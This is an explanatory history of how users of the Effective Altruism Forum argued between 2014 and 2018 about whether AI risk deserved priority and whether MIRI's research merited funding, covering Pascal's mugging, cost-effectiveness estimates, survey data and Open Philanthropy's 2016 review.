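# AI risk debates on the Effective Altruism Forum, 2014 to 2018

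## The forum and the organisations its users argued about

The Effective Altruism Forum is a public discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It opened on 10 September 2014 and relaunched with new software in November 2018. Between those dates, donors, researchers and sceptics used it to argue about AI risk, meaning the risk that AI systems more capable than people cause a global catastrophe, through accident or misuse. They disagreed about whether AI risk deserved priority over causes such as global poverty, and whether donors should fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They also disagreed about the first AI grants made by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker much larger than MIRI.

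### How effective altruists choose causes

Much of the movement's thinking starts from the claim that some charities do far more good than others. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If problem areas differ by similar amounts, the choice of area may matter more than anything a donor does afterwards. Effective altruists call that choice cause prioritisation, and they usually compare areas by scale, neglectedness and tractability.

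Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out the test around 2013, as the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry recounts, and the Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours took up Cotton-Barratt's version. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale means the good that would follow from solving the whole problem. Tractability, there under the name "solvability", is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars already go towards the problem. Fewer is better, because the first donors take the best opportunities and later ones meet diminishing returns. Put together:

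good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The units in the middle cancel, which is the point of defining the factors this way.

Ageing is a good example. It accounts in some way for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its physical causes, so it does very well on scale and neglectedness. But many scientists think ageing is extremely hard to prevent, which counts heavily against working on it now. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores, so losing four points for tractability cancels out a gain of four for neglectedness.

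Unlikely catastrophes can score very well on such a test. 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving all of a problem as equal to a certain 10% reduction in it. This is reasoning by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The organisation's table for scale also gives the maximum 16 points to a 10% reduction in the risk of extinction and 12 to curing cancer, which means it rates the reduction in extinction risk as a hundred times bigger. The organisation concedes that trade-offs between such measures are extremely uncertain and depend on how one values people in the future. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI risk came first among ten areas in 2016 on the organisation's own assumptions, and was over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which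 came last. Sceptics suspected a case of Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which the promise of a huge payoff seems to justify acting on a tiny probability.

Supporters of the test also saw problems with it. In *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016), Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned forum readers that the three factors overlap. The same neglect can raise a cause's score three times, once for neglectedness, again for importance because neglect has left the problem serious, and again for tractability because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches. This mistake was easy to make with AI risk, which had very few researchers in 2014.

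### The opening in September 2014

Ryan Carey founded the forum and ran it at first. He was a doctor from Melbourne who was studying bioinformatics in London and volunteering for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He announced the forum on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, in *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* (2014). The site had no institutional affiliation, and its stated purpose was to improve the quality of discussion and coordination among effective altruists. Until then their conversations had been spread over Facebook, Reddit and personal blogs, where newcomers had trouble finding what people had already said.

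The new site looked much like LessWrong because the company Trike Apps had built it from LessWrong's code. It had the same nested comments, searchable archive and karma, a running score that users earn from one another's votes. To guard against groupthink, the voting buttons were changed to read "I found this helpful" and "I didn't find this helpful". In *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum*, a post for the charity The Life You Can Save, Carey credited the user Robby Bensinger with the worry behind this change, that people vote for whatever they agree with, however weak the argument.

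The forum was small. Carey had carried over roughly 100 articles from an earlier group blog, which ran from 2012 to 2014, and users added 36 posts in the first three weeks and 43 by the end of the launch month. If the old blog produced those 100 articles in about two years, it averaged about one a week, not the 0.1 that Carey reported. At first a user needed 30 karma points to publish an article. Carey cut this to ten after the first month, and reported that nobody had yet written a comment that needed deleting.

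Carey expected users of both sites to care about good reasoning but to apply it to different subjects. Users of the new forum would propose projects, offer each other resources and discuss how to choose effective actions. Carey thought few of them would want to discuss the technical side of artificial intelligence or decision theory, and those who did would go to LessWrong. The early introductions support Carey's expectation of a different audience. Their writers included a mining geostatistician in Perth, a junior doctor, a board member of an animal-rights group in Wisconsin, several software developers who gave away part of their salaries, and a student in Canberra who wanted to do AI safety research.

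LessWrong readers were arguing about the forum's balance of topics before it opened. In the comments on Carey's announcement, one hoped the site wouldn't devote 10% of its conversations to the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and only 1% to policy. Another replied, perhaps as a joke, that a proper balance would be 99% and 0.001%. A third feared that the forum would lose most of its potential if LessWrong users made up four fifths of the community, and wanted to recruit people who worked full-time in public health and other charities. This commenter also thought there was too much mathematics on the front page.

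Forum users discussed AI from the start. The EA Forum archive dates several relevant posts to the summer of 2014, before the forum opened, though some of the archive's dates look unreliable. Cotton-Barratt wrote about how the speed of an AI takeoff should affect strategy. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote about when to do work that reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-run potential. Nick Beckstead, later a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, posted a conversation with Karnofsky and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about the "long-run" perspective in effective altruism. The conversation included members of two of the camps in the later disputes.

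### MIRI, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky concluded in its first years that aligning smarter-than-human AI with human values would be a problem, and most of its research turned to that problem. During the period of these debates, it worked mainly on mathematics and computer science. LessWrong grew out of blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2012, which is one reason so many people on the new forum already had opinions about MIRI.

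Coefficient Giving's *Our History* dates Open Philanthropy to 2011, when Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz asked GiveWell how to give well on a large scale, and together they set up GiveWell Labs to look for promising causes of any kind. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project three weeks before the forum opened. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, made clear that it was then still only a brand with a website. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

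OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, fifteen months after the forum. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from its funders. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It did not set up a for-profit business until 2019, so the forum's users in these years were arguing about a nonprofit.

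### AI risk becomes a public subject

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values even when they equal or surpass human abilities. The book became a *New York Times* best-seller. Katja Grace's notice of a reading group on it is dated 1 September 2014 in the forum's archive, nine days before the forum opened.

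Forum users also heard early about the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with existential risks. In the forum's first weeks, a Harvard student whose fellow organisers volunteered at the institute reported that it was working on publicity, on replacing science fiction with science in Wikipedia articles, and on conferences for academics and people who worked in AI. The student said the work was going much faster than expected. In January 2015 the institute gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of the field, and Musk announced $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. When OpenAI appeared that December, the World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015) mentioned the gift as a sign of how long Musk had been worried.

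Gifts of that size raised AI risk's standing but complicated the argument for giving more. On 80,000 Hours' table, a problem whose direct funding grows from $1 million to $10 million a year loses two points for neglectedness, which cuts the estimated value of the next dollar by a factor of ten if nothing else changes. Something else may change, though, because a field with money and respectable researchers may also be easier to make progress in. By August 2015, when a Vox article criticised effective altruists' interest in AI, discussion of the subject had spread beyond the forum.

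### The Alignment Forum and the relaunch of 2018

Technical researchers had their own website, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had established around 2015 for highly technical discussion, much of it close to MIRI's own research programme. On 10 July 2018 Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team announced a trial version of a successor in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018). Arnold wrote that the old site was hard to maintain and that newcomers struggled to join it. He added that "agent foundations" was one of several approaches to alignment, and that researchers who followed other approaches needed to be in touch with it. He also wrote that some of the researchers' needs called for a "semi-private forum".

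The Alignment Forum was semi-private. Only members could write on it, but everything they posted also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Members could promote good LessWrong comments to the Alignment Forum. Each site kept its own karma, so that a score on the Alignment Forum would reflect the judgement of technical researchers. One LessWrong user objected straight away to "explicit status stratification" and asked the designers to at least hide it from lower-status users.

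The full launch came on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented the site as a hub for technical alignment research, and said that most sciences have to balance specialists' conversations with a public discussion in which new people can prove themselves. The site had between 50 and 100 members at launch, and the organisers planned to add more slowly. They had asked the people invited to the trial how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale from one to five. The 34 who replied gave new theoretical research an average of 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Ordinary forecasting about when advanced AI might arrive got 2.2, which meant roughly one post every three or four months. The respondents wanted to read each other's work in progress, and questions about where to donate had no obvious place alongside it.

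MIRI's debate moved to the Alignment Forum in 2018. Habryka's team imported the content of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and planned to close the old site within weeks. Carey had pointed technical discussion towards LessWrong four years earlier, so the Alignment Forum was mostly a better site for discussions that the EA Forum had never tried to host.

The EA Forum relaunched in 2018 for practical reasons. Its volunteers had handed the site to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, in July 2017. CEA's *Changes to the EA Forum* (2017) explained that the community had grown a great deal and that volunteers would no longer have to coordinate the technical upkeep. Then Trike Apps said it would stop hosting the old software at the end of 2018. CEA's developers didn't know that code well, and they chose to adapt the new software that the LessWrong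 team had spent the past year building. The welcome post went up on 8 November 2018. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry names the new codebase and a dedicated team as what set this version apart.

CEA wanted a much busier site than Carey's. In *Why the EA Forum* (2018), its staff called the Forum the "online hub for figuring out how to do good", where anyone in the community could contribute rough notes as well as finished research. Popular posts now rose to the top of the page instead of sinking as newer ones arrived. Votes from users with more karma also counted for more. A "strong" vote was worth one point from a newcomer and six from someone with 1,000 karma. CEA admitted that this was more "elitist" but defended it as a way to keep standards high, and pointed out that the users with the most karma held quite different views.

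Moderation on the old forum had mostly meant removing spam and offensive posts. The new rules, which CEA set out in *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018), asked users to be accurate, kind and relevant, to make concrete predictions where possible, and to say what would change their minds. Moderators could delete abuse or needless rudeness, and users could no longer downvote much of a person's writing just because of who wrote it. The rules responded to complaints from some users, who had told CEA that they found posting intimidating and that posts often drew plenty of criticism but few useful suggestions. CEA said it had its own view on which causes deserved priority, but promised to moderate for the quality of discussion without favouring any conclusion.

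The relaunched site put posts about applying effective altruism to the world in a section called Frontpage, and posts about the movement itself in one called Community. CEA first described Frontpage as a section for posts that a reader who knew only the basic concepts could follow. A user asked whether a post on AI safety for people who already knew some machine learning would belong there. The staff replied that it would, and rewrote the description.

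## Should AI risk come before other causes?

In the autumn of 2016, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, summarized the case for AI risk on the forum. He argued that teaching an AI system every detail of what people value would take generations, so designers will settle for proxies, and the goals they give an advanced system probably won't match what they want. He claimed that a system with mismatched goals is likely to end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with human interests, and that AI systems can become intelligent enough to win such a conflict. He also said that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 years away or 150, and that progress would probably speed up near the human level, which would leave researchers little time to change direction.

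Soares concluded that people should start alignment research early, "if we can find relevant research problems to study". A reader could accept all four claims and still give to a malaria charity, because none of them is about how much one more researcher or donor can reduce the danger. Much of the debate about priority was over that question. The debate had started a year before Soares's post, with an article in Vox.

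### Dylan Matthews at Google

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who liked effective altruism, went to the movement's EA Global conference in 2015. The conference ran from 31 July to 2 August at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, according to NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), which reprints the opening of his article. Matthews knew the movement mostly for its gifts to global health charities, but he found people there talking mostly about AI. Several told him that world poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

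The reasoning behind that phrase starts from the number of people who might live in future. Boing Boing (2015) reprinted Matthews's modest version. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone up to 2015 will make up 0.0036% of it. Bostrom's figure was far bigger. In a passage that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Matthews gave it as 10^52 lives of 100 years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. Bostrom gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct. Even so, he calculated, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (Those inputs actually give about 10^30 lives, ten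 billion times more than Bostrom's answer, so he understated his own case.)

Matthews thought AI risk work was self-serving, since computer science graduates had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research. He also thought it might be self-defeating, because the only way he could see to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. He thought the argument from future people was a Pascal's mugging.

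### The mugger and the wizard

When Matthews raised doubts at the conference, people usually answered that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk beat fighting poverty, because so many future lives were at stake. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprinted his response, in which he imagines a wizard who says humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a magic spell. You can't be certain he is lying, and almost any chance that he isn't, multiplied by 10^52 lives, is a huge number, so by the reasoning Matthews had heard, you should pay him.

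The puzzle, which Matthews credited to Bostrom, came from Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. Yudkowsky worried that even if bigger threats deserve less belief, belief may not shrink fast enough to offset their size. On one common way of making Occam's razor precise, a hypothesis loses probability as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer, and a very short program can describe a very large number. In the notation Yudkowsky used, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, while 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The extra arrow barely complicates the mugger's story but makes the number of victims unimaginably larger.

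Yudkowsky was sure he didn't want to pay the mugger, but he couldn't state the rule against it and invited philosophers to solve the problem. Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in which Pascal hands over his wallet. Yudkowsky also told people who work on existential risk not to argue from tiny probabilities. He reasoned that if some projects have a medium-sized chance of success, they should get the money first. He also thought that anyone whose argument works however small the probability gets has stopped considering the facts.

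### Carey's reply and the comments on it

Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) appeared on the forum within days. Carey pointed out that MIRI had rejected the mugger's reasoning years earlier. One commenter replied that Matthews had never said otherwise and had reported what people at the conference told him. The commenter had also attended and heard the same thing. Karnofsky recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met years before argued mainly that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. So Matthews seems to have described the conversation accurately, even if MIRI's staff had a better argument. Carey granted that people should probably stop using the argument if it was annoying others even at EA Global.

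Responding to the charge of self-interest, Carey complained that critics would call people worried about AI uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and biased if they were. He cited Yudkowsky, who had wanted to build AI and had to switch to making it safe; Bostrom, who began as a philosopher; and Stuart Russell, who was an established AI professor before he took the risk seriously.

Wiblin (2015) came back to this in December in *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves*. He wrote that the early worriers were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that he had been studying genetics and economics himself. Most had felt powerless, he said, because they saw no clear solution and didn't think they were qualified to find one. He added that anyone who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant can't learn from anybody. One commenter noted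 that the money in computer science was in business, so a self-interested programmer would sooner believe in earning a high salary and giving some of it away. Another suggested a more charitable reading of Matthews, that computer scientists might be right about the problem but too quick to assume that the answer was more computer science, when it might be lobbying. Wiblin's points don't answer that reading very well, because they concern why people came to worry about AI, not how they chose a remedy.

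Carey answered the second charge by listing things other than AI research that people were already doing, such as briefing politicians, rallying researchers and forecasting the technology. The research itself aimed at what he called differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than raw capability. He thought it would be odd if every one of these made a catastrophe more likely. That is probably right, but one harmless item on the list is not enough for a donor, because the projects that get the money have to do more good than harm overall.

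Matthews also had doubts about AI itself. He wasn't sure that human-level AI was possible, that intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, or that an AI would act as an agent rather than just a tool. Carey replied that AI researchers' median forecast put even odds on human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050, that intelligence is what gave people power over animals, and that a very powerful tool would let one person rule everyone else. He argued that someone who is merely uncertain about such questions should put the odds closer to 50% than to zero.

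In the most useful comment, a reader asked for evidence that human-level AI would probably lead to something far more capable, that this would probably be bad, and that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. The reader had seen good arguments only for the second claim. Carey thought the first was well supported, because computers already beat people in a growing number of fields. He found the third harder to support. He cited some theoretical results at MIRI, millions of dollars from rich donors, a popular book and meetings with the British and German governments, but admitted that none of it yet showed a path to safe AI. Another commenter replied that this was why they weren't ready to put AI safety ahead of other causes.

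### Counting zeroes

Matthews doubted that anyone could estimate the chance of success well enough to act on it. In his example, giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the probability of extinction by 10^-17, saving an expected 10^35 lives, or by something like 10^-66, saving an expected less than a trillionth of a life. He had no faith that anybody could tell which figure was right.

Carey gave the two figures as 10^-15 and 10^-50. The second weakens the example, because with 10^52 lives at stake, even 10^-50 comes to 100 lives for $1,000. His main point was that Matthews had given no reason to put the odds of useful safety research below one in a hundred, let alone that low. The commenter who had been at the conference thought this didn't address Matthews's question, which was what a $1,000 donation would achieve, and that nobody knew the lower limit of a reasonable guess. Carey's advice about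 50% doesn't help much here. Four independent claims at 50% each have about a 6% chance of all being true, and even then the donor doesn't know what the $1,000 adds.

Alexander worked out what the smaller number, 10^-66, would mean. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders also tie in the presidential election, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10^-65. A probability of 10^-66 would mean that a gift to an AI charity is ten times less likely to work than this whole series of events is to happen.

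This is a good argument against using 10^-66, but it doesn't resolve the Pascal's mugging problem. If 10^52 lives are at stake, an action with any chance of success above 10^-52 saves more than one life on average, and nobody can show that the wizard's chances are lower than that. Carey's approach was more promising, because with a large enough probability the argument wouldn't need 10^52 lives. He also thought the argument could work without counting future people equally. If each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as the present one, together they would still matter more. But he needed an estimate of the chance of success.

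### Wiblin's calculation

Wiblin offered one in a separate forum post in December 2015. He wanted critics to stop using Pascal's mugging as a reply to AI safety work, and he described what a person in the field might believe:

- There is a 10% chance that people create a superintelligence in the next 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem.
- Five suitable people who start now and work on it for their whole careers add 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

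The team therefore has a 0.03% chance of making the difference (10% of 0.3 percentage points). Each member's share is 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin thought the last input was plausible, because five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%. People don't usually call volunteering on a US presidential campaign a Pascal's mugging, though he had earlier estimated that a volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result.

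A sceptic might divide each input by ten, giving a 1% chance of superintelligence, a 3% chance that early work can solve the problem, and a team that adds a thousandth of that. Each researcher's chance is then a thousand times smaller, about 1 in 17 million. That is slightly lower than the chance of the campaign volunteer with the worst odds, but far higher than the mugger's.

To compare this with other causes, suppose that failure would kill the seven billion people alive at the time, and ignore everyone born later. Each researcher then saves an expected 420,000 lives on Wiblin's inputs and 420 on the sceptic's. If a research career costs $4 million and a malaria charity can save a life for $4,000, the same money would save 1,000 people from malaria. AI research therefore saves far more lives on Wiblin's inputs, even without counting future generations. On the sceptic's inputs the malaria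 charity saves more, unless future generations count for something, in which case the argument about astronomical numbers applies again. These costs are only for illustration, but the result depends heavily on three inputs that nobody could measure.

Wiblin said it was completely reasonable to think his numbers were too optimistic. He also thought there were strong arguments for waiting, and for doubting that anyone could tell whether current work would help or harm.

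Several commenters objected that Wiblin was defending a different argument from the one people kept hearing. One quoted a recent *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, which repeated the calculation about a billionth of a billionth of one per cent. Someone answered that Bostrom had denied putting it to the journalist that way, but another commenter traced the calculation to one of Bostrom's own papers and reasoned that critics would keep answering it if the best-known academic in the field had published it. Wiblin's defenders said that critics should answer the strongest case before dismissing the work. One reader thought the astronomical argument was in a sense the strongest because it had the most far-reaching implications, though not the most robust.

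### The chance of making a difference

In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the subject on the forum and criticised both sides. People often reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging that the probability of an AI catastrophe is high. Thornley thought this reply failed because what matters is the probability that you make the difference. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet because the chance that the stranger can fix the coin is tiny.

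Wiblin's calculation passes this test because it ends with the probability of making a difference. Most of Soares's case and much of Carey's fail it, since they are mainly about how likely and how bad the catastrophe is. Thornley thought the chance of making a difference was high enough in 2026, partly because any reader was about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because even most people two degrees from a president have never changed a policy.

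A commenter agreed with Thornley about the test but said that he had left something out. The stranger in the story either helps or does nothing. People who work on AI safety might also cause a catastrophe, and many in the field believe that some respected projects are making one more likely, though they disagree about which. The calculation therefore needs another term:

expected benefit = (chance of averting a catastrophe − chance of causing one) × value of what is at stake

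If Wiblin's team had a 0.03% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.02% chance of causing one, two thirds of the benefit would disappear. If the chances were equal, the benefit would be zero, whether seven billion lives were at stake or 10^52. Matthews only briefly argued that AI safety work might be self-defeating, but this objection can weaken the case for putting AI risk first more than Pascal's mugging can, because increasing the number of future people doesn't offset it. Critics later made the same objection to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

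### How many effective altruists agreed

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015). They agreed that calling poverty a rounding error was indefensible, and said that people who focused on AI were a minority. A commenter added a weaker claim than that AI should come first, and one that was probably easier to defend: many people who wouldn't give their own next dollar to an AI charity would still want some of the world's money to go to AI safety.

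The movement's surveys suggest that Hutchinson was right about the minority. The 2014 survey reached 813 self-described effective altruists. In *What Cause(s) Do You Support?*, Gaensbauer (2015) listed 579 votes for poverty, 332 for AI risk and, as a separate item, 301 for existential risk; respondents could evidently choose several causes. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, which had 2,352 self-identified effective altruists, 37% made poverty their top priority. There was no survey in 2016. *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (2017) reported 601 first choices for poverty, about 41%, and 237 for AI, about 16%. The share of respondents who thought AI should get no resources had fallen from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6%.

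Poverty was still the most popular single cause in the 2018 survey, in which 2,455 of the 2,601 effective altruists rated at least one cause. AI was the top priority of 22.6% of the men and 9.3% of the women. It was more popular among the 523 respondents who belonged to the EA Forum than among the rest, so a reader of the forum could easily have overestimated its support. Matthews may have overestimated it at his conference for a similar reason. In 2017, 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area put AI at or near the top, compared with 44.6% elsewhere.

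These samples were not random, because the organisers asked groups, websites and individuals to pass the survey on, and people chose whether to answer. The categories also changed, and splitting the long-term future into several causes made each one look less popular. Changes over time are hard to interpret too. *Have EA priorities changed over time*, from the 2017 survey series, compared early members of the movement with newcomers. In 2015 the newcomers were less keen on poverty as a cause than the early members, but by 2017 this had reversed. Some early members may have changed their minds, or the people who cared most about poverty may have stopped answering, a problem that Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization* warned about in such comparisons.

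### What Matthews thinks now

When Matthews wrote his article, OpenAI didn't exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of Carey's critics had objected that earlier forecasts of human-level AI were wildly inaccurate, and in 2015 that was a fair reason for caution. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong not to take the technology seriously. He now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety.

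Matthews had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism, and had assumed that if AI was so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions were bad at prediction or had little reason to try. The people he met in 2015 included Chris Olah, who went on to found much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews also mentioned that Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. The actual figure was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

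All this is strong evidence that Soares was right to take superhuman AI seriously and that Matthews's doubts about the technology were misplaced. It is weaker evidence on whether donors in 2015 could reduce the risk. In the forum's discussion of Matthews's post, one sceptic accepted that the AI safety community had been right about the speed of progress but doubted that its work had made much difference, since companies had their own commercial reasons to study and control their models. Others pointed to government safety institutes, independent evaluators and the many people who had trained for careers in the field. Another commenter thought that early safety advocates might have made things worse by getting the future leaders of AI companies interested in the technology, which started the race between them sooner.

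## Was MIRI's research worth funding?

In June 2015, ten days after Soares became MIRI's executive director, a forum user told him that new effective altruists seemed to have a dangerous habit. They decided that existential risk mattered most, then that AI was the biggest existential risk, and then gave to MIRI with very little thought about that last step. Soares replied that some potential donors called to ask which group needed money most, and that MIRI had sent a number of them to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford the year before. But most donors couldn't have checked whether MIRI was the right choice even if they had tried, because it mainly produced mathematics that few people had the training to judge.

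### Logical uncertainty

MIRI's main research programme was highly reliable agent design (HRAD), an attempt to give a complete formal account of how an AI system should reason and decide. One problem it studied was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove. For example, a reasoner without the time or computing power to calculate the trillion-trillionth digit of pi should assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory gives the claim a probability of either 1 or 0, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

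A good method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements has to be consistent with logic, so that if one statement implies another, the first never gets the higher probability. It also has to learn from patterns, such as the fact that about a tenth of pi's known digits are 7s. Soares explained in 2016 that the obvious way to meet either requirement made it impossible to meet the other. His colleague Scott Garrabrant found a method that meets both, called logical induction.

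Logical induction works like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept charging 30 cents for claims that some far-off digit of pi is a 7, a program could sell every one and pay out on only a tenth, for an average profit of 20 cents, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Prices come to follow logical relations for the same reason. If A implies B but a share in A costs more, a program can sell A, buy B and keep the difference.

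A logical inductor can also treat a statement as probably true when given that it will later assign that statement a high probability. It can't prove that everything it will later prove is true, because any system that could do so would be inconsistent. The method is far too slow for practical use, but MIRI wanted it as a model of good reasoning.

### Why MIRI wanted theory first

Another questioner in 2015 asked how MIRI could make its work relevant without an advanced AI to test it on. Soares compared this to asking Andrey Kolmogorov, while he was formalising probability theory, how he would increase the chance that his theory proved useful. Kolmogorov could fairly have answered that he was still working out what "chance" meant. Soares thought AI was at that stage. Even with unlimited computing power, he wouldn't have known how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as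 making as much diamond as possible.

Soares's target for the next five years was what he called "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideally intelligent agent, and it treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Soares wanted a theory for an agent that is part of the world and has to reason about itself.

Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory himself, asked whether MIRI's work might be irrelevant if other people reached advanced AI by trial and error, or harmful if it helped them build unsafe AI. Soares accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He said he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years, with nineteen spent on hacks and one on patches. This answer holds only if the people who build advanced AI use the theory, and Open Philanthropy's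 advisers came to doubt that they would.

In its 2016 fundraiser post, MIRI explained why it expected to be needed. Soares thought people could align only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human AI, and that developers were unlikely to find one of these without a principled understanding of how their systems reasoned. MIRI also avoided problems that universities and companies were well placed to solve.

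That October MIRI (2016) held a second question session, "Ask MIRI Anything", and someone asked what would make the staff give up on MIRI. One staff member said they would consider MIRI less important if universities and companies were going to do the same research anyway. Another said they would leave if MIRI's research turned out to be weak and MIRI got no better at steering other people's research. Soares said he would have lost confidence in the approach if five years had passed without a result as good as logical induction. He counted logical induction as serious progress on two or three of the five big problems he had named in 2015, but said that "it isn't that big a result" and that it wasn't a tool for aligning actual AI systems.

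MIRI's staff had no simple way for a questioner with only college mathematics to judge the research, so they listed indirect evidence, some of it unflattering. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought logical induction was important, but no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory. One staff member gave a 70% chance that at least 40% of the machine-learning researchers who found AIXI useful would, after a couple of hours' thought, find logical induction at least a third as interesting. The prediction left out researchers who didn't already like this sort of theory, and the staff member expected them not to find logical induction compelling either.

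### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy had tried to judge the research directly earlier in 2016. MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result, logical induction, as its most noteworthy work from the previous 18 months. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why it mattered.

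The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper on how a theorem-proving system can reason about itself, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers thought the five results together were about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving HRAD's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that HRAD was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most of AI's recent progress, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

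The papers selected for review weren't quite MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for the selection to favor newer staff, to see what another hire might add, and it wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped with. No outside academic reviewed logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. So the review was less a test of MIRI at its best than of what more money would buy, which was more useful for a donor to know.

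Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of reservations about the research. Its staff were unsure of their verdict because few people were qualified to give one, and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. They also credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and thought the field needed some people who looked for ways standard approaches could go wrong. Part of the grant was meant to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had put into the review.

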